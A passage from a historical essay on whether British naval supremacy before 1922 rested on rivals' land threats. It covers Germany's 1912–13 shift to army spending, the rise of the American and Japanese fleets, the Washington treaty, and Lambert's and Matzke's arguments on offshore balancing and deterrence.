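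By 1912 Russia was recovering. That autumn Serbia and its allies drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its European territory, which left Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, with a stronger enemy to the south. Germany had also lost a confrontation with France and Britain over Morocco in 1911. Tirpitz used public anger over this to pass his last navy law in June 1912.

Tirpitz had little money left to follow up the law. In *Decay*, a chapter of their documentary history of the naval race, Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) describe how Eduard von Capelle, his most loyal collaborator, warned almost at once that its cost ruled out further increases. Any advance in speed or gun size would be difficult to match. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he would accept ten German ships to sixteen British for the next few years, according to a cable in the Rangitikei Advocate (*The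 German Navy*, 1913). This was slightly below the two-to-three ratio on which he had built his plan.

The following month the government introduced an army bill far larger than any it had proposed before. According to the Press Association's *Germany's Army*, the government explained in the preamble that the Balkan war had shifted the balance of power in Europe and that the army had not kept pace with the population. The bill would cost £9.5 million a year, plus a single payment of about £52 million. Since the central government's taxes could not cover this, the member states would have to pay a considerable part. The Reichstag agreed to a levy on wealth to fund the single payment, and the Social Democrats supported it.

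Skold calculates that the navy received 66 percent of the increase in defence spending in 1911, but under 9 percent in 1912 and under 2 percent in 1913. *The Origins of German Seapower*, Weir's 1982 dissertation on the navy and its suppliers, also dates the Reichstag's renewed preference for the army to 1912. This is the clearest case in the period before 1914 of a naval programme stalling soon after the danger on land grew.

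Two things weaken the lesson. The navy's budget stopped growing but stayed near its highest level, and the ships already ordered kept arriving. Germany had also partly created the danger it faced on land. The fleet it built against Britain gave Britain a reason to stay close to France and Russia, which made the German army's task harder, and the fleet also competed with the army for money.

The army's leaders had caused some of the delay themselves. For years the war ministry had resisted rapid growth, because a larger army would have had to take officers from outside the nobility and recruits from the socialist cities. The army had not asked for part of the money that the fleet received before 1912.

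### Had Germany reached its limit?

Bülow thought so, but some later writers disagree. In a passage quoted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, Ferguson argues that Germany "could and should have spent more on defence before 1914". He thinks the economy could have carried the cost, but the tax system and domestic politics prevented it. Skold goes further, describing a society that behaved as if it were at peace while it challenged its neighbour for control of the North Sea.

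The army bill supports them. On Skold's figures, German defence spending rose from 2.8 percent of national product in 1912 to 3.7 percent in 1913. His debt ratios imply a national product of about £2.2 billion, so the increase was worth roughly £20 million, nearly as much as the whole naval budget. The government found this money in one year, once it was frightened enough and the Reichstag was willing to tax wealth, but much of it came from a single levy that it could not repeat every year.

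French and Russian spending also makes it less likely that Germany faced a hard limit. According to the *Manawatu Herald*, France planned to spend £25.4 million on its navy in 1914–15 and Russia £26.1 million, each more than Germany. Both also kept very large armies, and neither was richer than Germany. Their fleets were still not as good as Germany's, in Russia's case because it was replacing ships it had lost to Japan. But a continental power could evidently afford both a large army and a costly navy if its government wanted them.

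Matching the British fleet was harder, largely because Germany also had a land frontier to defend. Skold's ratios imply that the two countries each spent roughly £80 million on defence in 1913. If Germany had given its navy 64 percent of that money, as Britain did just before the war, the German fleet would have received about £51 million a year, about the same as Britain's.

Britain could probably still have stayed ahead. To outspend such a German navy by sixteen to ten, it would have needed a naval budget of about £82 million, £30 million more than it planned for 1914–15. The extra £30 million was about 1.3 percent of British national product and would have raised total defence spending to about 4.5 percent. That was a heavy burden in peacetime, but the increase would have been only a little larger than the one since 1898. Germany's army therefore saved Britain a great deal of money, but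 it is much less clear that British supremacy depended on it.

### How Britain answered

In the winter of 1908–09 British ministers came to suspect that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and a public scare followed. The government ordered eight capital ships under the 1909 programme, twice the German yearly rate. To pay for battleships and pensions, the People's Budget introduced new taxes, including taxes on landowners, which became law after a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. German landowners had refused shortly before to pay for their country's fleet.

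According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), this decided the race almost as soon as it began, as clear-headed observers in both countries recognised at the time. British debt hardly grew over this period. By Skold's figures, Britain raised its naval budget from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914, yet its debt fell as a share of national product.

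Britain also brought more of its fleet towards home waters, closing distant stations under Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy from 1904. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, withdrew battleships from the Mediterranean and left more of that sea's defence to small craft. France concentrated its own battleships there, and Britain accepted some responsibility for the French Atlantic coast.

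These moves depended on the understandings with France and Russia, and Germany's army had helped to produce at least the one with France. France had a powerful neighbour on its eastern frontier and could not easily face a second enemy at sea. The threat on land made French ships less dangerous to Britain, though it did not stop France from spending more on them. Land threats therefore helped British supremacy through diplomacy.

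Britain and Germany also tried to limit the naval race by agreement. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin. Britain wanted to keep its lead more cheaply, while Tirpitz wanted a ratio that gave his fleet a real chance in war. He would accept a different ratio only in return for political concessions. The talks failed, and the Reichstag passed the navy law that summer.

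The size of Britain's lead depends on the ships counted. The figures below come from the parliamentary return of 1896, Skold and 1914-1918-online:

| Date | Ships counted | German strength as a share of British |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Completed battleships (46 British, 20 German) | 43% |
| 1898 | All large surface warships | 13% |
| 1914 | All large surface warships | 44% |
| 1914 | Capital ships, on Skold's count | 68% |
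| 1914 | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, finished or under construction (45 British, 26 German) | 58% |

Germany improved its position on every measure but never reached equality. On Skold's count it attained the two thirds that Tirpitz had wanted. Britain had by now replaced the two-power standard with a simpler aim, a fleet at least 160 percent the size of Germany's. The Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, a teaching resource, also gives this figure. With 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 26, Britain exceeded the minimum by three ships, though this was an easier test than the two-power standard.

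### Did Germany drive British policy?

In the older account, associated with the American naval historian Arthur Marder and with Kennedy's book on the Anglo-German antagonism, Germany built a battle fleet close to the British coast. Britain had to respond by bringing its ships home, building more of them and giving up its habit of avoiding alliances. Rose disputes this account in *Between Empire and Continent*.

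Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, two historians of British diplomacy, argue that Britain sought agreements with France and Russia chiefly to protect its empire. Russia could threaten India by land, where the Royal Navy was of little use. On this view, Britain would have wanted an understanding with Russia even if Germany had built no battleships. Ferguson also considers the German danger overstated.

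In a related argument about the navy, Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert stress the cost of the Boer War, which pushed ministers to look for savings, and new technology such as torpedoes, submarines and fast battlecruisers. They also think the Admiralty wanted overall superiority over every modern fleet, above all the French and American ones, and planned to achieve it through quality and mobility more than numbers. Rose gives the example of Gibraltar, a new major station from which ships could reach the North Sea in thirty hours or protect trade elsewhere.

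Critics reply that some of this work relies on the wrong documents. Neilson judged the navy's priorities from Foreign Office and Cabinet documents and a few private letters, and used almost nothing from the Admiralty's own records. Skold adds that how battleships were used matters more than why ministers ordered them, and that by 1909 they served mainly to keep Britain ahead of Germany.

The revisionists' case is strong for Fisher's early reforms. British spending on new ships first peaked in 1904–05, and 1914-1918-online holds that fears of France and Russia still guided British naval policy until well after 1906. But by 1906 Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet, and France was becoming a friend. The doubling of construction after 1908–09 is hard to explain without Germany, and McKenna's critics in Parliament compared the British programme mainly with the German one.

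Rose asks why the British public felt so much more strongly about the German navy than about any other. Part of his answer is that launches and fleet reviews made the race a public spectacle, and that the press and popular fiction fed the scares while naval experts were often calmer. Because Parliament voted the money, this public feeling left the experts with less influence over the budget than a purely strategic account would suggest.

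Calling the race already won may also overstate how safe Britain was. In 1908–10 Germany spent almost as much as Britain on new ships. If British ministers had held spending at the 1908–09 level for several more years, Germany would have come close to equality in dreadnoughts, the only ships that then counted in a main battle. Britain won because it could afford to respond quickly and its politicians chose to do so.

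### Supremacy in home waters and across the world

British supremacy in home waters did not collapse before 1914. The German fleet spent most of the war in port, and British ships blockaded Germany from a distance. It is harder to argue that supremacy survived in other seas. Skold thinks Britain shrank from a world power to a regional competitor because it had brought so many ships home and damaged its prestige.

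That judgement is too harsh in Germany's case. The British Isles lie across Germany's routes to the Atlantic, so a fleet that kept the German battleships in the North Sea also protected British trade in distant oceans from them. A battle squadron in the Pacific would have added very little. German cruisers could still sink merchant ships, but they could not take control of an ocean.

The concentration gave no such protection against powers outside Europe. American and Japanese battleships did not have to pass the British Isles, and by 1914 Britain relied on friendship with both countries in their own waters. Britain's fleet was still easily superior to any rival's. But Kennedy's definition of naval mastery also requires a navy to be able to use its superiority far from home, and Britain could do that only as long as the German fleet stayed in port or no other power challenged Britain.

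## Did the supremacy end because of Germany, or because industry and navies spread beyond Europe?

Germany made British naval supremacy expensive, but the United States did more to end it. In 1922 Britain agreed by treaty that the American battle fleet could be as large as its own. Japan also became a strong naval power in these years. Both the United States and Japan were insular powers, so the cost of guarding land frontiers explains little about either country's fleet.

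### An American fleet without a land threat

The United States increased its naval spending from $22 million in 1890, or 6.9 percent of federal spending, to $139 million in 1914, or 19 percent, according to *The Position of the Powers, 1885–1914*, another chapter of Kennedy's 1987 book. At about $4.87 to the pound, that was a rise from £4.5 million to £28.5 million. The 1914 figure was more than Germany, France or Russia planned to spend on its navy in 1914–15. Kennedy still ranks the American fleet third, with fewer dreadnoughts than Germany. Some of the money went on surplus bases at home that local politicians wanted. But when the British warship designer Sir William White toured American yards in 1904, he found 14 battleships and 13 armoured cruisers under construction.

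US federal spending more than doubled between 1890 and 1914. If the navy had kept its 1890 share, it would have received about $50 million in 1914. It received about $139 million because Congress gave it a larger share. Congress did not take the extra money from the army, which tripled in size after 1900 but still looked insignificant beside the armies of Serbia or Bulgaria. The army and navy together cost less than 1 percent of national product.

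The United States had faced no dangerous land frontier before the 1890s, so a safer frontier cannot explain the money it then spent on its navy. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, traces the new navy to the early 1880s, when manufacturers were looking for foreign buyers and politicians began to pay for steel warships. But foreign trade made up only about 8 percent of American national product in 1913, against 26 percent in Britain, and the American merchant fleet stayed small. The navy grew more from hopes of future markets and influence than from a need to protect existing trade. The easy victories over Spain in 1898 seemed to prove Mahan right, and the war left the United States with the Philippines to defend.

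The earlier weakness of the American navy is even harder to explain with the distraction argument. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, which Kennedy uses, the United States was already manufacturing more than Germany in 1860. But an undated table from *Brassey's*, in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, lists 29 American armoured ships against 34 German, 75 French and 82 British ones. The table doesn't separate new ships from old, so the American total may include many of little value.

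Patrick O'Brien offers a better explanation in *Hegemony as an Anglo-American Succession, 1815-2004* (2005). From 1823 the United States claimed the western hemisphere as its sphere of influence. Britain's command of the sea kept other European powers from seizing territory there, so Americans got much of the benefit of a large navy without paying for one.

O'Brien also says that overland expansion compensated governments in Washington, as it did those in St Petersburg and Vienna. The American case is weak support for the distraction argument, which depends on armies having used up the public money available for ships. Americans went west because they saw an opportunity, and no hostile army forced them to turn away from the sea. Settling the continent took labour and private capital rather than an army paid for with public money.

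### Japan's fleet and its army

Japan had no modern battleships when it went to war with China in 1894. Ten years later it had six, all built in British yards. *Sea Strength Of The Principal Naval Powers* includes an undated count, probably from the early 1900s, that gives Japan 98 torpedo vessels and submarines built or under construction, compared with 58 for the United States and 140 for Germany.

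Japan had very little industry, but its government wanted a fleet badly enough to buy one abroad. In 1900 Japan's total industrial potential was about an eighth of Britain's, on Bairoch's estimates, and it produced only 2.4 percent of the world's manufactures. Economic growth therefore explains Japan's fleet less well than America's. In 1895 Russia, France and Germany had forced Japan to give up Port Arthur, which it had taken from China. Kennedy quotes a Japanese statesman, Baron Hayashi, who concluded: "If new warships are considered necessary we must, at any cost, build them."

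Geography helped Japan, because the nearest part of the Asian mainland belonged to a weak Chinese empire and the other great powers were far away. When Russia fought Japan in 1904–05, it had to supply its army along 6,000 miles of railway.

But Japan did not get the full benefit of being an island, because it wanted territory in Korea and Manchuria and needed a large army to take it. It lost tens of thousands of soldiers in the war against Russia and paid for the war with loans from London and New York. By the end of 1905 it was close to bankruptcy. Kennedy says it never had enough capital for industry, infrastructure and the armed services together. This partly supports the idea that armies and fleets compete for money, although Japan needed its army more for expansion than for defence.

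### Why Britain settled with both

Britain was giving way to the United States long before the Americans had a fleet worth fearing. O'Brien writes that after the War of 1812 governments in London "invariably appeased Washington", citing disputes from Texas and Oregon to Venezuela and Panama. "Invariably" is strong, but these disputes show that British supremacy had limits near the American coast even in its best decades. Around 1900 Britain dropped its claim to an equal share in a canal across Central America and accepted a new Alaskan border over Canadian protests.

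Britain had several reasons not to resist the United States. The navy could not defend Canada's land frontier. Sending a fleet across the Atlantic would have left fewer ships to face France and Russia, the powers Britain feared most in the 1890s. Britain also imported much of its food, and the United States was a leading supplier, so a war would have cut off grain along with other trade. Here Britain was the distracted power, because its European rivals kept it from concentrating its forces against the United States.

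Britain allied with Japan in 1902 mainly because Russia threatened both countries' interests in China. Britain agreed to fight beside Japan if a second power joined Russia in a war against Japan. France therefore had good reason to stay out of the war of 1904–05, and Japan destroyed much of the Russian navy without Britain losing any ships. The alliance also made it easier for Britain to bring battleships home from the Far East.

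Britain could make these concessions because they did not endanger the British Isles. It could leave the Caribbean to the Americans, or the seas around Japan to the Japanese, and still feed its people and prevent an invasion, which it could not be sure of doing if Germany controlled the North Sea. But the concessions left British trade and colonies in both regions partly dependent on another government's goodwill.

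### Britain's share of world industry

Kennedy bases his economic explanation partly on Bairoch's estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing output, which the table gives as percentages. kwharbaugh's blog post *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005) copies them from Kennedy's book, and a textbook table, *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, has the same figures for the years it covers.

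| | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| France | 5.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Russia | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | – |

Britain's share of world manufacturing doubled between 1830 and 1860, peaked around 1880 and then fell by two fifths, although its industry kept growing. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, British industrial potential rose from 73 in 1880 to 127 in 1913. Over the same years Germany's rose from 27 to 138, and that of the United States from 47 to 298.

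Britain's fall is steeper in the *Modern History Sourcebook* series, from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.0 percent in 1913, while the United States rises from 23.3 to 35.8 percent. In both series, Britain has about 14 percent in 1913, well behind the United States.

In *Britain as Hegemon?* Kennedy explains that steam power and railways helped every country, but helped the United States, Russia and central Europe most, because more of their resources lay far inland. Britain could already move much of its coal and grain by water. In a large land state, a railway could open up whole regions whose produce had been too expensive to transport. Industrialization therefore took away some of the advantages of small maritime states.

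By 1914 the United States had about 250,000 miles of railway. In the half century before 1900, the cost of carrying a bushel of wheat from Chicago to London fell from 40 cents to 10. British investors helped pay for the American railways, and much of the capital they sent abroad built railways and harbours in countries that later competed with Britain.

Industrial shares do not translate directly into fleets, however. If the two-power standard is applied to the shares in the table, with France and Russia as the two powers, Britain fails in 1830, with 9.5 percent against their combined 10.8, although its navy then faced no serious rival. It passes from 1860 to 1900, including the years when French and Russian warships alarmed Parliament. It fails again in 1913, when both countries were on friendly terms with Britain.

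The early estimates are also a poor guide to naval capacity because they count handicrafts along with factory goods. They put China at 29.8 percent of world manufacturing in 1830, three times Britain's share, but a large output of hand-woven cloth did not enable a country to build steam warships. The figures become more useful late in the century, when a country's steelworks and shipyards limited the size of its fleet.

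### Could growth alone have ended it?

In the earlier budget example, a rival could overtake Britain by growth alone. Germany fell short of that, but the United States could have done it without any change in Europe. In 1913 Britain spent 3.2 percent of its national product on defence, and the United States spent less than 1 percent. If the United States had spent the same share as Britain and increased its naval budget in proportion, that budget would have been over £90 million, against £51.6 million for Britain in 1914. To match it, Britain would have had to raise its defence spending to nearly 5 percent of national product. The United States, with more than twice Britain's industrial potential, could then have raised its budget again with less strain.

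American growth could therefore have ended British supremacy even if every land rivalry in Europe had stayed the same. But before the First World War the United States did not want to end it. The country was very secure and had little reason to pay for a fleet larger than Britain's when Britain kept making concessions to it.

For the years before the United States became a naval power, O'Brien gives more weight to continental Europe. He thinks British primacy depended much more on the weakness of defeated rivals, and on the European powers' preoccupation with each other, than on any extraordinary British strength. That could be true of 1830 but not of 1913. Weak and preoccupied rivals may explain why Britain held its lead so cheaply, but the lead could not last once the United States, an insular power, had grown.

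### The case against decline

Some historians of British foreign policy, including Neilson and Gordon Martel, deny that Britain was in decline before 1914. They object to reading the weakness of the 1940s back into the Edwardian years. Neilson calls the decline a "myth" in the subtitle of *Greatly Exaggerated* (1991).

Much of the naval evidence supports them. According to Kennedy, Britain spent more on its navy than any country except the United States before and during the First World War. But in 1914 the British naval budget was about 1.8 times the American one, so the United States must have overtaken Britain during the war.

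Britain's economic position also looks stronger when measured per person. In *A History of Western Society*, a table that also comes from Bairoch puts British industrialization per head in 1913 at 115, behind the United States at 126 but well ahead of Germany at 85 and Russia at 20. Broadberry and Burhop, in *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II*, find that output per worker in the two countries' factories was broadly similar between 1871 and 1938, although Germany had taken a substantial lead in part of manufacturing. Germany had caught up with Britain's total output largely because it had more people.

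If British industry was about as efficient as German industry, better management at home could have slowed the fall in Britain's share but not prevented it, because countries with much larger populations were adopting the same machines.

Kennedy's tables show how much each economy could have contributed to a long war, whereas Neilson and Martel are concerned with the power Britain had in 1914. Kennedy warns that such statistics are "abstract until placed within a specific historical and geopolitical context", and that countries with equal industrial output could differ greatly in power. But he thinks Germany had probably overtaken Britain in national power by 1914, which the revisionists would not accept.

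The revisionists have the better case on the state of the navy in 1914. Their case is weaker on how long Britain's lead could last, because its supremacy had come to depend on the United States choosing not to compete in building warships.

### The Washington treaties of 1922

During the war the United States did start to build. In 1916 Congress approved a programme meant to give the country a navy second to none, and by 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan all had new battleships planned or under construction. The United States then invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington. The treaty that they signed in February 1922 set these limits on the total tonnage of capital ships:

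| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five governments also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A second treaty, between Britain, the United States, Japan and France, replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with a promise to consult one another. Kennedy says the treaties "froze" the battle fleets and pushed competition towards aircraft.

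He calls the equality between Britain and the United States "nominal" and says the Americans were glad to leave the race. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, of which Britain had many, and Britain kept its worldwide bases, so the Royal Navy could still do more in distant seas than the American navy. But for the first time since Trafalgar, a British government had formally given up the aim of having the strongest battle fleet.

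Rivalries on land in Europe poorly explain why British supremacy ended. In 1922 the continental powers were weaker at sea than they had been for decades. German crews had sunk most of their own fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919, revolution had ruined the Russian navy, and France and Italy each accepted a third of British strength in capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty. If British supremacy had depended mainly on its European rivals being weak at sea, it should have been unusually safe. Britain instead accepted parity with the United States because it did not want to compete in shipbuilding with a richer country that had no land frontier to defend.

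Germany still did much to bring this about. Britain borrowed heavily from the United States to fight Germany for four years, and O'Brien notes that Washington insisted on full repayment. The war also gave Congress a reason it had lacked in peacetime to build a larger fleet. Without the war, the United States might have kept a smaller fleet for much longer, despite its wealth.

### When did it end?

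Historians could choose several dates for the end of British supremacy, and the choice affects which cause looks most important.

| Date | What changed | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1884–89 | French building pushes Britain into large programmes | A continental power that could afford ships |
| 1901–05 | Britain gives way over the canal and allies with Japan | Insular powers outside Europe |
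| 1912 | Britain sets its standard against Germany and withdraws battleships from the Mediterranean | German industry and the German fleet |
| 1922 | Britain accepts equality with the United States | American wealth and the cost of the war |
| 1941–45 | The United States becomes the leading naval power | American wealth, and war with Germany and Japan |

The earliest date is the least convincing, because a supremacy that has become expensive has not ended.

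Britain stopped meeting the two parts of Kennedy's definition of naval mastery at different times. After about 1905 it could no longer count on making its superiority felt in American or Japanese waters, though it had seldom tried to near the United States. It kept a fleet superior to any single rival until the war. By 1912 the German fleet had made it hard to maintain that superiority and also make it felt overseas, so dating the end of the supremacy to that year favours the view that Germany was the main cause.

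One could also argue that the change came during the First World War and that governments formally recognised it in 1922. According to a 1988 review in The Spectator, Kennedy holds that great wars confirm shifts in power that have already taken place in production. The United States fits this pattern, since it had overtaken British industry before 1900 and emerged from the war with a claim to naval equality. Germany fits it poorly, because it had also overtaken British manufacturing by 1913 but lost its fleet.

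The argument that British supremacy ended in 1941–45 depends on distinguishing between Britain losing supremacy and another country gaining it. From 1922 until the Second World War, no country had naval mastery in Kennedy's sense. The British and American battle fleets were equal, and Japan, with three fifths of the strength of either, could hope to control the seas near its own coast because the other two navies were so far away.

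## Did Britain itself keep challengers away?

British governments did keep some challengers away. After 1815 they prevented France from holding the best harbour for an invasion of England, and in 1856 they and their allies forced Russia to give up its Black Sea fleet. But they needed continental armies both times, and British strength sometimes pushed a rival into building more ships. Most governments also found the British fleet less frightening than a large army across the border, so they seldom allied against Britain.

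Historians such as Andrew Lambert and Rebecca Matzke give ministers and admirals much of the credit for British supremacy. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson think that other powers have rarely had much reason to combine against a leading sea power. If either pair is right, danger on land explains less of British supremacy than proponents of the distraction argument claim.

### Keeping France out of Antwerp

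Lambert, a naval historian at King's College London, describes British policy in *No More Napoleons* (2025) as offshore balancing, in which an island power stops any one state from dominating the continent and leaves most of the land fighting to allies. The American scholars John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt recommend the same policy to the United States today, and the Mariners' Museum says that national security scholars treat nineteenth-century Britain as the model for it.

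This policy centred on the Scheldt, the river that links Antwerp to the North Sea. Its mouth lies almost opposite the Thames, and Napoleon had assembled a fleet there to threaten an invasion. In an article for Aspects of History, Lambert writes that British ministers began to plan for peace in late 1812, after Napoleon's retreat from Russia. They wanted to take Belgium from France and join it to the Netherlands under a friendly Dutch king, and they had secured this before the Congress of Vienna met. The Duke of Wellington added a line of forts and a plan for British, Dutch and German troops to meet a French invasion together.

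Belgium broke away from the Dutch in 1830. Britain then worked for a treaty, signed in 1839, in which all five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. If France invaded, it could expect the other four to resist.

This policy could limit French sea power even when no continental army was moving. France lost a port, its shipyards and a good place to launch an invasion, so a French fleet of the same size was less dangerous to England. The settlement also addressed the danger raised in the evenly matched version of the argument, that one state might gain control of its neighbours' shipyards and sailors.

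Lambert thinks the policy also saved Britain money, which its ministers badly wanted because of the war debt. With the Scheldt in safe hands, they could bring the army home and shrink it. They cut naval funding too.

The plan depended on other countries' soldiers. During the crisis of 1840 the King of Prussia asked Wellington to command his armies against France, and Wellington accepted with the British government's approval. He would have brought about 25,000 British troops. Lambert believes Wellington's name was enough to deter the French. This is hard to check, because France also faced a coalition of four great powers, and Schroeder suspects France's war preparations were largely a bluff.

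Lambert is sometimes generous to British strategy. He calls the 1809 expedition to Walcheren, an island at the mouth of the Scheldt, a success because it destroyed a naval base and freed troops for Spain. Most historians call it a failure. It never reached Antwerp, and about 4,000 of its 40,000 soldiers died, nearly all from fever.

The events of 1914 better support his view of the Scheldt. Britain had prepared an expeditionary force that could defend Antwerp, but sent it to help the French army instead. Antwerp fell, and the Germans used the Belgian ports of Ostend and Zeebrugge to attack British shipping. Lambert thinks these attacks nearly won the war for Germany. Even so, the German battle fleet did not move to Belgium, and Britain kept control of the surface of the sea.

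### The threat to enemy bases

Lambert also argues that Britain deterred its rivals by preparing to destroy their naval bases, mainly Cherbourg, the French base on the Channel. Barritt and Bosbotinis (2025), in *No More Napoleons*, a two-part review of the book, write that the navy's "Coastal Defence Ships" had a misleading name, since they were well suited to attacking Cherbourg. The government also built a harbour on Alderney, a nearby island, from which ships could watch the base.

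The navy tested these methods against Russia in the Crimean War. In the Baltic, steam gunboats and mortar vessels destroyed fortresses at long range with very few British casualties. In the Black Sea, the allies captured Sevastopol, and British engineers blew up its dry docks. Britain had assembled a larger force to attack St Petersburg in 1856, but Russia made peace first. That April the navy bombarded Southsea Castle as a demonstration for Queen Victoria, foreign diplomats and the press.

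A government that watched this had reason to hesitate before building a fleet. Warships need docks, and Britain had shown that it could destroy in one campaign docks that had taken decades to build. For such a government, the obstacle to sea power would have been the threat of British attack, which it would have faced even without an army to pay for.

Russia is the best example of a rival that Britain kept down by force, through the ban of 1856 on a Black Sea fleet. But France had helped impose the ban, and had sent the larger army to Sevastopol. In the autumn of 1870, while Prussia was defeating France, Russia announced that it would no longer obey the ban. Without French help, Britain accepted the change at a conference in London the next year. The war on land helped a naval rival of Britain by keeping Britain's former ally busy.

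France did the opposite of what Britain wanted. Louis Napoleon opened the great new dockyard at Cherbourg in August 1858, two years after the demonstration at Southsea, and France launched the *Gloire* in 1859. Lambert replies that new rifled guns had already made Cherbourg's defences out of date and that HMS *Warrior* helped to win the race. This explains well how Britain beat France, but it also means that the threat to Cherbourg had not kept France from mounting a challenge.

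### A policy or a series of reactions?

Britain funded its navy substantially over the whole century, but the money came in bursts, often after a scare. Another review, *No More Napoleons* in Aspects of History, says that "continuous and substantial funding" sustained British naval strength. But Lambert's own article describes deep cuts after 1815, and in the 1890s members of Parliament complained that governments enlarged the navy only under public pressure.

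Lambert's answer, quoted by Barritt and Bosbotinis, is that offshore balancing "was a process, not a conclusion". Britain had to keep adjusting as threats changed and old enemies became allies, like France in 1854. This describes the diplomacy well, but it makes the theory hard to test. If cutting the fleet, enlarging it, joining an alliance and staying out of one all count as offshore balancing, almost any British decision would fit the theory.

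He takes a more modest view of British strength than the subtitle of his book, *How Britain Managed Europe*, might suggest. He calls offshore balancing a "strategy of relative weakness" and doubts that it is an obvious choice for the world's dominant power. Lambert (2013) had already described reliance on sea power as "a recognition of profound weakness". States such as Venice and Holland turned to the sea because they had too few people and too little land to become great powers on the continent.

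Britain could therefore shape Europe only when it had partners there. Wellington's 25,000 men would have mattered in 1840 because Prussia had a large army. Good policy helped Britain take advantage of divisions on the continent, but Lambert's account does not suggest that it could have made up for their absence.

### Matzke's three crises

In *Deterrence through Strength* (2011), the American historian Rebecca Matzke defends the navy's influence against the doubts about the Pax Britannica that Ross reports. She studied three disputes between 1838 and 1846. McGrath, a retired American naval officer, summarises them in *Pax Britannica* (2014), a favourable review.

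The first was with the United States over the borders of Maine and Oregon. Britain strengthened its forces on the Great Lakes and off the Pacific coast. American politicians knew that the Royal Navy could blockade or attack their main ports, and their own navy was small and scattered. Matzke concludes that Britain kept the territory it considered vital, gained a naval base and avoided a war that would have hurt its trade.

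The settlements were compromises, though. In 1842 the United States received about 7,000 of the 12,000 square miles disputed on the Maine border. In 1846 it gained the mainland of Oregon up to the 49th parallel, while Britain kept Vancouver Island. O'Brien counts both disputes as cases of Britain appeasing Washington. Either description fits, since each government gave up land to avoid a war. By the time it signed the Oregon treaty, the United States was also at war with Mexico, which gave it a reason to settle other than British naval power.

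In China deterrence failed. Matzke thinks the emperor did not know how strong the Royal Navy was, because earlier agreements had kept its warships out of Chinese waters. Britain then fought the Opium War of 1839–42 and won. China had no fleet that could have challenged Britain elsewhere, so the war shows what British ships could do to a weak coastal state, but it does little to explain why France or Russia did not build more ships.

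The third dispute was the Syrian crisis of 1839–41, when Britain drove Mehemet Ali's forces out of Syria. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, said that France could no more think of opposing Britain in the Mediterranean "than of conquering the moon". France backed down. According to McGrath, the British bombardment of Acre also impressed American officials and made them more willing to compromise over their own borders.

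Critics say that eight years are too few to support conclusions about a whole century. Matzke partly anticipated this objection by discussing the Crimean War and the British squadron sent towards Constantinople in 1878 to support the Ottomans against Russia. McGrath considers her conclusions sound and also cites Abraham Lincoln, who wanted "one war at a time" and gave way to Britain in the *Trent* affair of 1861, after a Union warship had seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship.

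Lincoln's phrase can equally support the distraction argument, because he was fighting a rebellion on land and could not risk a naval war too. To separate the effect of British strength from that of the rebellion, Matzke would need cases in which the opponent had no serious trouble elsewhere.

The years she chose have another drawback as evidence about fleets. In each crisis Britain tried to make another government do something within months, such as withdraw an army or accept a border. Britain could succeed in this without discouraging a naval rival, because a government that backed down might start building warships to avoid backing down again. France did this after 1840, when it turned to steam and planned a larger fleet.

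### What British ministers thought

Some British statesmen said that quarrels on the continent helped them. In July 1887, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote to his ambassador in Paris that he could see "a silver lining" even in the great black cloud of a Franco-German war. France and Russia had just wrecked an agreement over Egypt that he had negotiated with the Ottoman sultan.

Salisbury's relief is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, but he did not rely on rivals being distracted. Two years later his government passed the Naval Defence Act on the assumption that France and Russia might fight Britain at sea even with Germany next to them. In a memorandum of May 1901 he also argued against an alliance with Germany, calling isolation "a danger in whose existence we have no historical reason for believing". He gave the credit there to the fleet, writing that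 allies would not have saved Britain from Napoleon if Napoleon had commanded the Channel.

Francis Bertie, a senior Foreign Office official, came closer to the evenly matched version that November. By then Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France and Russia the Dual Alliance. Bertie wrote that Britain could "hold the balance of power between the Triple and Dual Alliances" and that the two were unlikely to combine against it. He thought both sides needed a strong Britain, and that Britain would lose this advantage by joining either one.

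Bertie was trying to win an argument about the German alliance, so he had a reason to make Britain's position sound comfortable. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, replied within days that Britain could not assume isolation would remain safe just because it had been safe before, and he signed the alliance with Japan two months later. British officials evidently knew that a divided Europe helped them, but they disagreed about how far they could count on it.

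### Did Britain cause the divisions or use them?

McGrath goes further than Salisbury or Bertie did. He writes that Britain aimed "to ensure that France would continue to have to divide its attention" between its army and its navy. He cites no document for this in his review, and he admits that he prefers books that favour sea power. If he is right, the land threats that distracted France were partly the result of deliberate British policy and not just luck.

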